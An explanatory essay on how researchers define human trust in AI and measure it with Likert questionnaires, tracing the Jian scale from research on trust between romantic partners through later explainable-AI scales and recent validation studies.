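# Measuring trust in AI with Likert questionnaires, and whether explainable AI should aim at trust

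## What trust, reliance and a valid questionnaire are

Trust in AI is the attitude of a person who depends on an AI system without being able to check everything it does. Psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors engineers (who study how people work with machines) research it because too much trust leads people to follow a system's mistakes and too little leads them to discard good advice. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how experimenters evaluate users' trust, divides the methods into self-report (asking people about their trust), physiological measures and observation of behaviour, and finds that self-report is the usual choice. Researchers disagree about whether self-report ratings measure trust, and about whether designers of AI systems should try to raise trust at all. Both disagreements depend on the meanings of a few terms that people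 use interchangeably in everyday speech.

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with chest pain, and an AI system suggests that the cause is a blood clot in the lung. A researcher asks the doctor to rate the statement "I can trust the system" from 1, "not at all", to 7, "extremely". She circles 5, then either treats the patient for a clot or overrides the system. The statement and its answer format come from the Jian scale, a 12-item questionnaire from 2000 that is still widely used.

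### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The system correctly diagnoses, say, 90 in 100 patients like this one. That success rate is a large part of its trustworthiness, which is a property of the system for a given task and does not depend on the doctor's opinion. The doctor has concluded from a few earlier cases, a colleague's remark and the maker's brochure that the system is usually right. This judgement is perceived trustworthiness, and it may be too favourable or too unfavourable. Her trust is her attitude towards depending on the system with this patient, and her reliance is whether she follows its diagnosis.

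*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines: the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. A doctor who already had a scan that settled the diagnosis would not need to trust an AI system's answer, and if a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody, she would not be vulnerable.

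The emphasis on vulnerability owes much to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Lee and See called this the most widely used and accepted definition, but they defined trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. They also allowed the trusted agent to be an autopilot, while Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a trusted party that seems to act with a will of its own.

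That second change rests on a model by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The doctor believes the system is usually right, trusts it, intends to follow its recommendation, and orders the treatment. Lee and See placed trust at the attitude stage because workload, the user's confidence in her own skill and the effort of using the system also affect her behaviour. A researcher who equates trust with behaviour will count the effects of all these as trust.

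Researchers have not settled on one definition of trust. In *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak and colleagues surveyed experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and their supplementary materials list the definitions they found. Nine studies used Lee and See's definition or an earlier one by Lee and Moray, five used the definition by Mayer and colleagues, and another ten used a total of nine other definitions.

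People can rely on something without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. Mayer and colleagues described an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee appears to trust his colleague, but he sees no risk in cooperating. Similarly, a doctor may follow an AI system she does not trust if her hospital requires it. A doctor may also trust the system but still do the work herself, because a mistake could kill the patient.

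Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model this with two thresholds. The doctor trusts the system once she has seen enough signs of its trustworthiness to pass her trust threshold, which is lower in people who are generally inclined to trust. She acts on that trust only if the same signs also pass a behaviour threshold, which rises with the risks of the case and falls with the benefits. So two doctors with the same opinion of the system may trust it to different degrees, and the same doctor may follow it on a sprained ankle but override it on a suspected clot. The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues leave the question of how people combine the signs to experiments.

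A questionnaire may not be able to separate trust from perceived trustworthiness. Many questionnaires add together answers to "The system is reliable", which is about the system, and "I can trust the system", which is closer to a statement about the doctor. Schlicker and colleagues want separate measures. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, doubt that the two can be cleanly separated, or even that they should be, since judging a system to be capable is often part of what people mean by trusting it. They accept that the two differ, because people's ratings of a system's ability correlate only imperfectly with their ratings of trust.

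Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust AI, because to trust someone is to count on their good will or sense of obligation. Software has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI as something to trust even if the philosophers are right. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That reply seems sufficient for measurement, because researchers want to measure the user's attitude.

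### Calibration

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See drew a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, which they called calibrated trust. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to overreliance, where the doctor follows the system when it is wrong. Below the diagonal, she trusts the system too little and may override correct diagnoses. Lee and See called this shortfall "distrust", but other researchers reserve that word for the expectation that a system will fail or do harm. A related term from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, "warranted trust", belongs to the debate about what explanations are for.

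A doctor's trust can be about right on average but wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See added two further ideas, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. A doctor who circles 5 whether the system is right 60 or 95 times in 100 has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A doctor who trusts the system on lung scans but not on rare skin diseases shows high specificity.

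The diagonal is harder to find in practice than on paper. Which number from 1 to 7 matches a system that is right 90 times in 100? Schlicker and colleagues raise this difficulty, and they also find three different meanings of "calibrated trust" in the literature:

- perceived trustworthiness that agrees with the system's actual trustworthiness
- trust that agrees with some characteristic of the system, often its accuracy
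- behaviour that accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones

They would call agreement between perceived and actual trustworthiness an accurate assessment, and they regard correct acceptance and rejection as behaviour that comes later. They also warn against confusing an accurate judgement with a justified one. If a system has been right about 200 patients and fails on the next with no visible sign of trouble, a doctor who followed it was wrong about that case but had good grounds for following it.

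### Why researchers ask several questions

Researchers can observe reliance directly by counting how often the doctor follows the system. When the answer is a number, they can also compute the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between her first estimate and the system's that she moves across. If she first estimates the chance of a clot at 40%, the system estimates 80%, and she revises hers to 60%, the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

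Nobody can observe an attitude in this way. Psychologists call such an unobservable quantity a construct, and they infer it from things it ought to affect, chiefly people's answers to questions. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, conclude that questionnaires suit trust, that behavioural measures suit reliance, and that researchers should stop using one to stand for the other. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues instead that ratings capture only people's perception of their own trust, whereas choosing to rely on something demonstrates trust. On Lee and See's definition, reliance doesn't always demonstrate trust, since the doctor who is under orders relies on the system without trusting it. But the paper fairly warns that people may report their own attitudes badly, and it recommends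 combining several kinds of measure.

The usual questionnaire has a form that the American psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. A Likert item is one statement with graded answers. A Likert scale is a set of such items on the same subject, whose answers researchers add up or average into one score. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, who examined the use of these scales in research on robots, complain that people confuse the number of items with the number of answer options. A paper may report a "five-item Likert scale" when the researchers asked one question with five possible answers. (The answers to a Likert item now typically run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The Jian scale's run from "not at all" to "extremely", but researchers usually treat the two formats alike.)

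Before adding up the answers, researchers reverse the scores for unfavourable statements. If the doctor gives a 2 to "The system is deceptive", it counts as 8 − 2 = 6 in her total. Adding the scores assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 5 to 6, and statisticians still argue about how much harm this assumption does.

A questionnaire should measure trust with several statements because a doctor's answer to any one of them depends partly on accidents, such as a word she reads oddly or the patient she saw an hour ago. Over several statements, these accidents tend to cancel out. A single statement may also cover only one part of a complicated attitude. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for something like trust in robots, with five to nine answer options each. By their standards of design and statistical testing, only 3 of 110 papers from four years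 of the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction used Likert scales properly.

### Reliability

Reliability is how free a score is from random error. Researchers can check it by giving the same people the same questionnaire twice, though a doctor's trust may really have changed in the meantime. More often they check internal consistency, which is how far the items rise and fall together in one sitting, and report a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it is

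alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is their mean correlation. A correlation of 0 means that two items have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means that they move together perfectly.

The formula follows from assuming that each answer is the sum of the person's attitude and a random error, and that the attitude accounts for a share r of the variance (the spread of answers across people) in each item. When a researcher adds up k items, the attitude affects all of them in the same direction, so its variance grows to k²r. The errors are independent of each other, so their variance grows only to k(1 − r). The attitude's share of the total variance is then k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)), and dividing top and bottom by k gives alpha. With a mean correlation of 0.3 between items, one item has a reliability of 0.3, four items reach 0.63 and twelve reach 0.84.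 Researchers usually ask for at least 0.7. Some prefer omega, a related coefficient that allows some items to reflect the attitude more strongly than others.

Alpha grows with the number of items, so similar values can describe very different questionnaires. Everett and colleagues list a dozen trust scales with between 3 and 40 items. One with three items has an alpha of 0.97, and one with 25 has an alpha of 0.94. By the formula for alpha, the average correlation between items must be about 0.92 in the first scale, which makes its items close to repetitions of one another, but only about 0.39 in the second.

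Alpha also does not detect errors that repeat from item to item, such as some people's tendency to agree with any statement they are given. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question and 60% agreed again when the researchers reworded it negatively. If every item in a questionnaire is favourable to the system, this tendency raises alpha because it makes the answers more alike.

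### Factor analysis

A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has two groups of six items, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same group and 0 between items in different groups. The mean correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27, and alpha is 0.82, well above the usual minimum, even though the two groups are uncorrelated.

Factor analysis is the standard check. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between the items. Suppose that doctors who rate the system as reliable also tend to rate it as dependable, and that doctors who find it deceptive also find it underhanded, but that answers about reliability are a poor guide to answers about deception. At least two factors are needed to reproduce this pattern. The analysis also gives each item a loading, which measures how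 strongly the item goes with a factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to decide how many factors there are. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify beforehand how many factors there are and which items belong to each, then test how well the data fit.

Either way, the researchers have to name the factors themselves. A factor they label "trust" could in principle be liking for the product, or comfort with technology in general.

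### Validity

A questionnaire score is valid if the evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended construct. *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales*, a study of questionnaires for Swiss teachers, points out that reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything above the square root of its reliability, so a trust score with a reliability of 0.49 could never correlate with reliance above 0.7. But a reliable score may still be invalid. Twelve questions about the look of the system's screen might have an excellent alpha but would not measure trust.

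Four terms recur in the literature:

- **Construct validity** is the general claim that a score reflects the intended construct. The doctor's score should reflect her attitude to depending on the system, and not her mood that morning.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Doctors who score high on one trust questionnaire should score high on another.
- **Discriminant validity** is separation from measures of different constructs. A trust score should not simply duplicate a familiarity score, since a doctor may know a system well and think little of it.
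- **Criterion validity** is agreement with some outside yardstick. Ratings should fall when an experimenter makes the system less accurate, or they should predict which doctors will follow it.

Papers do not always use these words the same way. Everett and colleagues note, for example, that some use "convergent validity" to mean that the parts of a single questionnaire correlate with one another.

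Criterion validity is especially hard to establish for trust, because no available criterion measures trust itself. If ratings fall when the system becomes less accurate, they could still be measuring only perceived trustworthiness. Ratings that fail to predict reliance may still measure an attitude well, if high stakes or a hospital rule determined what the doctors did. Researchers defending a trust questionnaire therefore have to argue from several results together, and critics can contest each of them.

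### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why an AI system gave an output, for instance by marking the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. Many of its supporters expect explanations to increase trust. But experimenters who report on "trust" may have measured either an attitude or a behaviour, so their results can seem to conflict because they measured different things.

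Scharowski and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and found that explanations raised trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions and measured trust with a questionnaire. They found that explanations improved understanding but did not change trust. The tasks and explanations also differed, so comparing the experiments cannot prove that the choice of measure produced the difference. Still, a reader who saw only the word "trust" in both papers would think the results conflict, although Lai and Tan measured reliance and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

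## How machine trust questionnaires grew out of research on trust between people

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers measuring people's trust in machines took some of their theory and questions from psychologists who studied couples. A few of those ideas applied easily to machines, but others needed much reinterpretation.

### Questionnaires about romantic partners

Larzelere and Huston (1980), in *The Dyadic Trust Scale*, wrote eight statements to measure trust in a romantic partner. They regarded trust as the belief that the partner is benevolent, meaning concerned for the couple's shared interests as well as their own, and honest, meaning that one can believe what they say about their plans and intentions. The statements include "My partner is perfectly honest and truthful with me" and the reverse-scored "My partner is primarily interested in his (her) own welfare." Scores rose with love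 and intimate self-disclosure and were lowest for ex-partners, as expected if the scale measures trust.

Other researchers soon used the statements for different relationships and in different languages. A Turkish version measured hotel employees' trust in their managers. In *Validation of the Polish version of the Dyadic Trust Scale*, Woźniak, Cieślak and Janicka (2025) gave the eight statements to 208 people in Poland and kept five. They dropped the other three, all unfavourable to the partner, because these were too weakly related to the common factor.

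Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, divided trust into three components:

- **Predictability** is the belief that a partner acts consistently. A typical statement is "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner".
- **Dependability** is the belief that the partner is an honest and caring sort of person, whom one can count on when there is a risk of being hurt.
- **Faith** is confidence about a future that past experience cannot settle, as in "I feel secure in facing unknown new situations".

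They expected the components to develop in this order as a relationship matured. They began with 26 statements and used factor analysis to choose 17, according to Campbell and Camanto's *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*.

The scale became very popular, though researchers rarely checked it. Campbell and Camanto recently gave the original 26 statements to a large sample and again found three factors, with slightly different statements in each. The theory seems to predict that trust grows as a relationship lasts, but trust scores were about equally high among 387 people in relationships of less than six months and 460 people in relationships of more than five years. New couples may really trust each other that much, or their answers may express hope and infatuation.

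In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel now calls the 1985 study, which grew out of his undergraduate thesis, seriously under-powered, with too few participants for firm conclusions. He thinks the scale has held up anyway, because any question about someone's confidence in an expected outcome will measure trust. On this view, people can trust almost anything, including AI, and can even trust the moon to rise. This is much looser than Lee and See's definition, which requires vulnerability.

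### From partners to pumps

Bonnie Muir, who studied how operators supervise automated equipment, combined the predictability, dependability and faith from Rempel and his colleagues' research on couples with a theory by the sociologist Bernard Barber. Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will be competent in their roles, and that they will meet their obligations to others. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes Muir's model as a grid with Barber's expectations as rows and Rempel's components as columns. For an automatic pump, predictability might mean that it runs the same way from day to day, dependability that it is a sound pump, and faith that it will cope with untested conditions.

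Muir and Neville Moray tested these ideas in 1996 on people who ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Their model of trust had six components: predictability, dependability and faith, plus competence, responsibility and reliability. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer. None of Larzelere and Huston's eight statements is about the partner's competence, so adapting them to pumps required more than replacing "my partner" with "the pump".

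The expected order of development did not carry over to machines either. Muir and Moray had predicted that trust would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, but their results suggested the opposite order, as *Revisiting Trust in Machines* recounts. Lee repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed pasteurisation plant and 12 male students, then with engineering students, and also adapted it to a partly automated car in a driving simulator. In these experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor of overall trust from beginning to end. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran further replications in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* because an earlier attempt had failed to reproduce Muir and Moray's result.

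Three different patterns are therefore on record for machines: the order Muir and Moray predicted, the order they found, and no change at all. With samples as small as 12, some of the disagreement may be chance. It would also be hasty to conclude that trust in machines is an exception, since Campbell and Camanto could not confirm that trust between people grows in stages.

Other researchers borrowed from the couples research more selectively. In 1989, Lerch and Prietula asked people about the predictability and dependability of a source of problem-solving advice, but left out faith. Each team chose its components according to its own theory, a practice the makers of the Jian scale objected to.

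### How Jian and colleagues built their scale

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 technical report for the US Air Force, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues set out to derive a questionnaire from data. They objected that earlier researchers had chosen their questions on theoretical grounds, had assumed without testing that trust and distrust are opposites, and had assumed that trust in machines resembles trust in people. They copied their method from a study of comfort in sitting, co-written by a member of their team, in which comfort and discomfort had turned out to involve different things.

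Jian and colleagues took 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word had a positive, a negative or no relation to trust. The students also wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust between people, in automation, and in general, and Jian and colleagues added new words from these descriptions. They then removed words that most of the students considered irrelevant in all three contexts and words on which the students disagreed, such as "assertion". They made an exception for words from earlier questionnaires, so they kept "familiarity" although the students had rated it as unrelated to trust. According to the report, the resulting list had 96 words.

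Next, 120 students rated how closely each of these words was related to trust or to distrust, on a seven-point scale. Each student considered either trust or distrust, in only one of three contexts: in general, between people, or between people and automated systems. Words rated high for trust tended to be rated low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95 and −0.96, so the researchers decided that one questionnaire could cover both. They then took the ten words most positively related to trust in each context and the ten most negatively related. Because the lists overlapped, this left 15 favourable words and 15 unfavourable ones.

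In the last experiment, 30 participants each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of these 30 words on a scale from "Totally different" to "Almost the same", which took between one and two hours. For example, they rated how similar "Love" and "Sneaky" are in relation to trust between people and automated systems.

The researchers had ten participants for each context and wanted to know whether that was enough. They calculated how far the average ratings moved when they added one more person:

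S(n) = sum over all pairs of (A(n) − A(n − 1))²

where A(n) is a pair's average similarity according to the first n participants. By the tenth participant, S was 3.2 for general trust, 6.5 for trust between people and 3.2 for trust in machines, and they called the ratings reliable. A low value is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tenth person can shift an average by only a tenth of the distance between their rating and the previous average. Even if all ten people had answered at random, S would have fallen to about 19. The actual values are well below that, so the participants did broadly agree about the words. They had not yet seen a questionnaire, however, and S therefore gives no information about the reliability of one.

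To turn the words into a questionnaire, Jian and colleagues first tried factor analysis on the ratings of the 120 students, but they found the factors hard to interpret. Two words can be equally close to trust without being close to each other. They turned to cluster analysis of the similarity ratings. This method starts with every word in a group of its own, merges the two most similar groups, and repeats until only one group is left. The result is a tree, and cutting it at a chosen level of similarity leaves a set of clusters. They aimed for about as many clusters as the 11 to 13 groups of words in their factor analysis, so the length of the questionnaire was partly their own choice. They wrote one statement for each of 12 clusters, including these eight:

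| Words in the cluster | Statement in the Jian scale |
|---|---|
| lie, cheat, phony, betray, falsity, deception, misleading | The system is deceptive |
| steal, sneaky | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| beware | I am wary of the system |
| integrity, honor | The system has integrity |
| loyalty, fidelity | The system is dependable |
| love, friendship, promise, honesty, trustworthy, reliability | The system is reliable |
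| entrust | I can trust the system |
| familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

The other four statements are about suspicion, harm, confidence and security. Some statements are close to the words in the clusters they stand for, but others required a good deal of interpretation. "The system is reliable" stands for a cluster that includes "love" and "friendship", and the researchers do not explain in the report how they got from those words to reliability.

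### What similar vocabulary shows

Jian and colleagues also used the word ratings to compare trust in machines with trust in people. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the five words most related to trust in all three contexts. The other two were "honesty" and "integrity" for people, and "honor" and "familiarity" for machines. Together, the three top-five lists contained seven different words out of a possible 15. The order of the words in the cluster trees was also similar for people and machines, with a correlation of 0.89. Jian and colleagues concluded that people do not think of trust differently in different kinds of relationship, and that findings about trust between people may apply to machines.

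The data support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Students at one American university associated much the same words with each kind of trust. This suggests that people will understand what a questionnaire is about if it uses everyday words for trust to describe a machine.

But none of these participants had to use or depend on a machine during the experiments. They were judging the meanings of words, and someone who knows that loyalty goes with trust could rate it highly without knowing what loyalty would mean in a pump. The doctor deciding whether to follow an AI diagnosis, by contrast, has a particular system in front of her, and she may find that a word like "loyal" doesn't apply to it.

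The word "trust" could also keep its meaning while the reasons for trusting change. The 120 students rated the word "competence", but it did not reach the top ten in any context, so the Jian scale has no statement about it. Yet competence was the main basis of trust for Muir and Moray's operators. The two results are compatible because competence is a good reason to trust a pump, even though the word is not close in meaning to "trust". A method that selects words by their closeness to "trust" will tend to find near-synonyms and miss reasons. To find out whether trust in machines works like trust in people, researchers have to study people who are using machines. The pasteurisation experiments come closer to doing this, although their samples were small.

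In the word ratings, the students rated distrust less extremely than trust when they thought about people, but not when they thought about automated systems. This difference was statistically significant. Jian and colleagues suggested that people find it unpleasant to think of others in terms of distrust. If so, people may be more willing to call a machine deceptive than to call a colleague deceptive, and equal scores for the two might not mean equal trust.

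### The missing validation

Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales check published questionnaires against 13 guidelines. The Jian scale meets six, for a rating of 46%. The reviewers credit the researchers with describing how they generated and removed items, among other things. Their main criticism is that the researchers tested words, while the final questionnaire consists of statements. They could not find an account of how the words became statements, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. They also found no definition of trust, no measure of reliability and no test of validity.

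The criticism that the statements were untested seems the most serious. Participants judged that "deception" resembles "lie", but only answers to the statements themselves can show whether people who agree with "The system is deceptive" will disagree with "The system has integrity". The lack of a definition makes this problem worse, because nobody can check whether the 12 statements cover what they are supposed to cover.

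Another of the reviewers' objections probably arises from two swapped captions in the report. The reviewers noticed that the clusters behind the 12 statements seem to match the diagram labelled as trust between people, not the one labelled as trust in machines. But in the report's description, the machine clusters group "fidelity" with "loyalty" and "suspicion" with "distrust" and "mistrust", which also matches the diagram labelled as trust between people. If the captions were swapped, the statements do come from the data on trust in machines.

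Jian and colleagues called their questionnaire a "proposed" scale and never claimed to have validated it. They described the experiment it still needed, in which people would use a system, the system would be made worse, and researchers would see whether reliance and trust ratings fell together. They also wrote that they had developed the scale to measure a general feeling of trust in automated systems, rather than trust in a system the respondent had used. They thought this general score could serve as a baseline for predicting trust in a particular system. The scale still became one of the most widely used in human factors research, often as a measure of trust in one particular system. The way it was constructed can't show whether it works for that purpose, so that has to be judged from later studies.

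### A scale for explainable AI

Many more questionnaires followed. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) describe a divided field in which established researchers use the questionnaires they know, newcomers struggle to choose one, and many people write their own, which makes results hard to compare. They call the validation of these questionnaires "spotty".

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built a new scale using statements from earlier ones. They were advising researchers in an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and they reviewed earlier scales for statements that would suit it. Many were unsuitable. For example, a questionnaire about robots asked whether the robot was friendly, and one about aerial photographs asked how many errors the respondent expected to make in 200 trials.

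Hoffman and colleagues also criticized the Jian scale. They called the statement about integrity problematic because nobody had explained how a machine could act with integrity. They considered the statement about familiarity unnecessary, since experimenters already know how much experience their participants have with a system. They thought the statements about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness all measured the same thing, but they liked the one about wariness and kept it.

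Their recommended scale has eight items, with five possible answers from "I agree strongly" to "I disagree strongly". Most come from a French questionnaire about cruise control by Cahour and Forzy. In outline, the respondent rates whether:

- she is confident in the tool and feels that it works well
- its outputs are very predictable
- it is very reliable, so that she "can count on it to be correct all the time"
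- she feels safe relying on it for the right answers
- it is efficient, in that it works quickly
- she is wary of it (from the Jian scale)
- it can do the task better than a novice (from Schaefer's scale for robots)
- she likes using it for making decisions (from a scale by Madsen and Gregor)

Some of these items are odd measures of trust. If a system is right for 90 patients in 100, a doctor whose trust is well calibrated should disagree that she can count on it to be correct all the time, and her disagreement will lower her trust score. Liking a system may also be separate from trusting it. In their own review, Hoffman and colleagues mention a study by Merritt in which factor analysis separated liking from the other parts of trust.

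Hoffman and colleagues advised researchers to ask for ratings repeatedly during an experiment, because trust changes as people see a system succeed and fail. A single rating at the end would not show, for example, that a user lost trust after one strange mistake and slowly regained it. The earlier scales they reviewed all measured trust as a fixed state after the task was over.

Hoffman and colleagues gave weak evidence that their scale works. They argued that it must be reliable because most of its items overlap with the Jian scale, which "was shown empirically to be highly reliable", and because it resembles Madsen and Gregor's scale, which had an alpha of 0.94. But the only reliability figures in the 1998 report on the Jian scale are for the similarity of pairs of words, and the George Mason reviewers found none for the questionnaire in the journal version. Madsen and Gregor's alpha applies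 only to their own set of items. Hoffman and colleagues also inferred from the overlap with the Jian scale that their scale has content validity, meaning that its items cover the construct. The overlap shows only that they chose much the same items as earlier researchers, so the new scale may omit anything those researchers missed.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the paper, describes the method as "cherry-picking" from existing scales and again bases its case for the trust scale's reliability on the older questionnaires. The 2018 paper also introduced a scale of users' satisfaction with explanations, which was tested directly. The researchers asked 35 practitioners to judge its items, calculated an alpha of 0.86, and checked whether good explanations scored higher than bad ones. They reported no such tests of the trust scale.

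## The case that questionnaires can measure trust in AI

A questionnaire may work even if its makers never showed that it does. Researchers had used the Jian scale for more than 20 years before McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it broadly with AI applications. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, they concluded that it is a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. Their results are an important part of the case for questionnaires, but the case begins with the definition of trust.

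### Why ask people about their trust

If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, the natural way to learn about it is to ask the person who has it. Behaviour is a poor substitute because people with different attitudes can behave in the same way. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes two people who both decide to rely on a system, although only one considers it trustworthy. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, add that people may use a machine because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. In their view, nobody can measure trust accurately without a validated questionnaire.

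Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. An experimenter who recorded only reliance would have missed the difference, and one who collected only ratings would have wrongly predicted that people would use some aids more than others. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both.

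Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reach a similar position using the model by Mayer and colleagues. Trust is one of six components in that model, an attitude that follows judgements of trustworthiness and precedes risky behaviour. Kohn and colleagues list two ways to measure this attitude, self-report and physiological recordings such as brain activity, and see different weaknesses in each. Self-report is cheap and, as *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes, can cover many aspects of trust, though people may misremember what they felt.

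A standard questionnaire also lets researchers compare studies. If one team reports an average of 5 on the Jian scale and another reports 3, their participants have at least answered the same questions. But according to McGrath and colleagues, a review by Kohn and colleagues identified 30 separate scales and found that researchers most often used their own questions, many of them single items. Even a standard scale needs testing, because its flaws affect every study that uses it.

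### Testing the Jian scale on AI

In January 2023, McGrath and colleagues recruited 270 Americans online and gave each of them a short story about one AI application: a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis. Half read that the system had performed well, and the others that it had performed badly. In the bad phone-plan story, participants were told they had chosen the assistant's top suggestion last time, found that it had poor reception and too little data, and were stuck with it for six months. In the good version, they had been happy with it.

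A second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking one. The bad phone-plan assistant had listed companies first if they paid for it, without telling you, and you ended up with a more expensive plan than you needed. The good assistant had ranked the plans on quality alone.

After reading their story, participants filled in the Jian scale and then rated three statements about their intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." The table gives the average trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of the variance in intentions that the researchers could explain without and with the trust scores.

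| What varied, and application | Trust, bad story | Trust, good story | Effect size (d) | Variance explained without trust | Variance explained with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, car | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 | 35% | 77% |
| Performance, phone-plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 | 42% | 73% |
| Performance, medical app | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 | 64% | 88% |
| Integrity, car | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 | 32% | 70% |
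| Integrity, phone-plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 | 54% | 74% |
| Integrity, flight-booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 | 49% | 80% |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For the phone-plan assistant in the first study, it is (5.03 − 3.38) / 0.86 = 1.9. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the good story has about a 91% chance of reporting more trust than a randomly chosen reader of the bad one. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large, so all six effects are very large.

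Jian and colleagues had said their scale still needed a test similar to this, though with a system in real use.

McGrath and colleagues used regression, which predicts one quantity from several others, to explain intentions. They added the predictors in steps, starting with age, gender and education, then a general tendency to trust machines, a general tendency to trust people, the version of the story the person had read, and finally the trust score. Before the trust score was added, the other predictors explained between 32% and 64% of the variance in intentions. Adding it raised the figure by between 20 and 42 percentage points, to at least 70% for every application.

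That result is still substantial because trust came last, so it was credited only with differences that the other predictors had not explained. Among people who had read the same story, those with higher trust scores were much more inclined to follow the system, so the scores reflected more than which story someone had read.

### What the stories leave out

Nobody in these studies used an AI system or stood to lose anything by trusting one. A pilot study confirmed that readers saw some risk in the situations described, but Lee and See's definition requires a person to be vulnerable, and these readers only imagined being so. Someone who has just read that an assistant left her with a useless phone plan can easily tell which answers fit the story. The results show that people use the scale's statements sensibly, which the word ratings it was based on could not show. They are weaker evidence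 about the attitude of a doctor who must decide whether to follow an AI's diagnosis.

The link between trust and intentions has a similar weakness. Participants rated both within a few minutes, on seven-point scales, so a passing mood or a habit of choosing high numbers could affect both sets of answers. The statements also resemble each other. Across the two studies, answers to "I can trust the system" correlated with intentions at between 0.81 and 0.92. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, then "I would follow the system's recommendation" is nearly a statement of trust. The high correlation may therefore show that two sets of questions about trust agree, rather than that trust predicts something else. (People also don't always do what they intend, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge.)

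McGrath and colleagues did not ask how much participants liked the system or how satisfied they would be with it, so the scores could reflect a general feeling that the system is good or bad. Their factor analysis separated most of the favourable statements from the unfavourable ones, which is relevant to whether trust and distrust belong on one scale.

### Three questions instead of twelve

Twelve questions are too many for an experimenter who wants to follow trust from one moment to the next, and stopping to answer them may change how people treat the system. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short Jian scale from three of the items:

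- I am confident in the AI assistant
- The AI assistant is reliable
- I can trust the AI assistant

They chose these three items by using data from their first two studies to compare all 12 on four criteria: each item's correlation with the total of the others, its correlation with intentions, and how leaving it out changed alpha and the average correlation between items. The three chosen items were most often among the best. The weakest was "I am familiar with the system", whose correlation with the rest of the scale never exceeded 0.39. This supports Hoffman and colleagues' view that the item is unnecessary.

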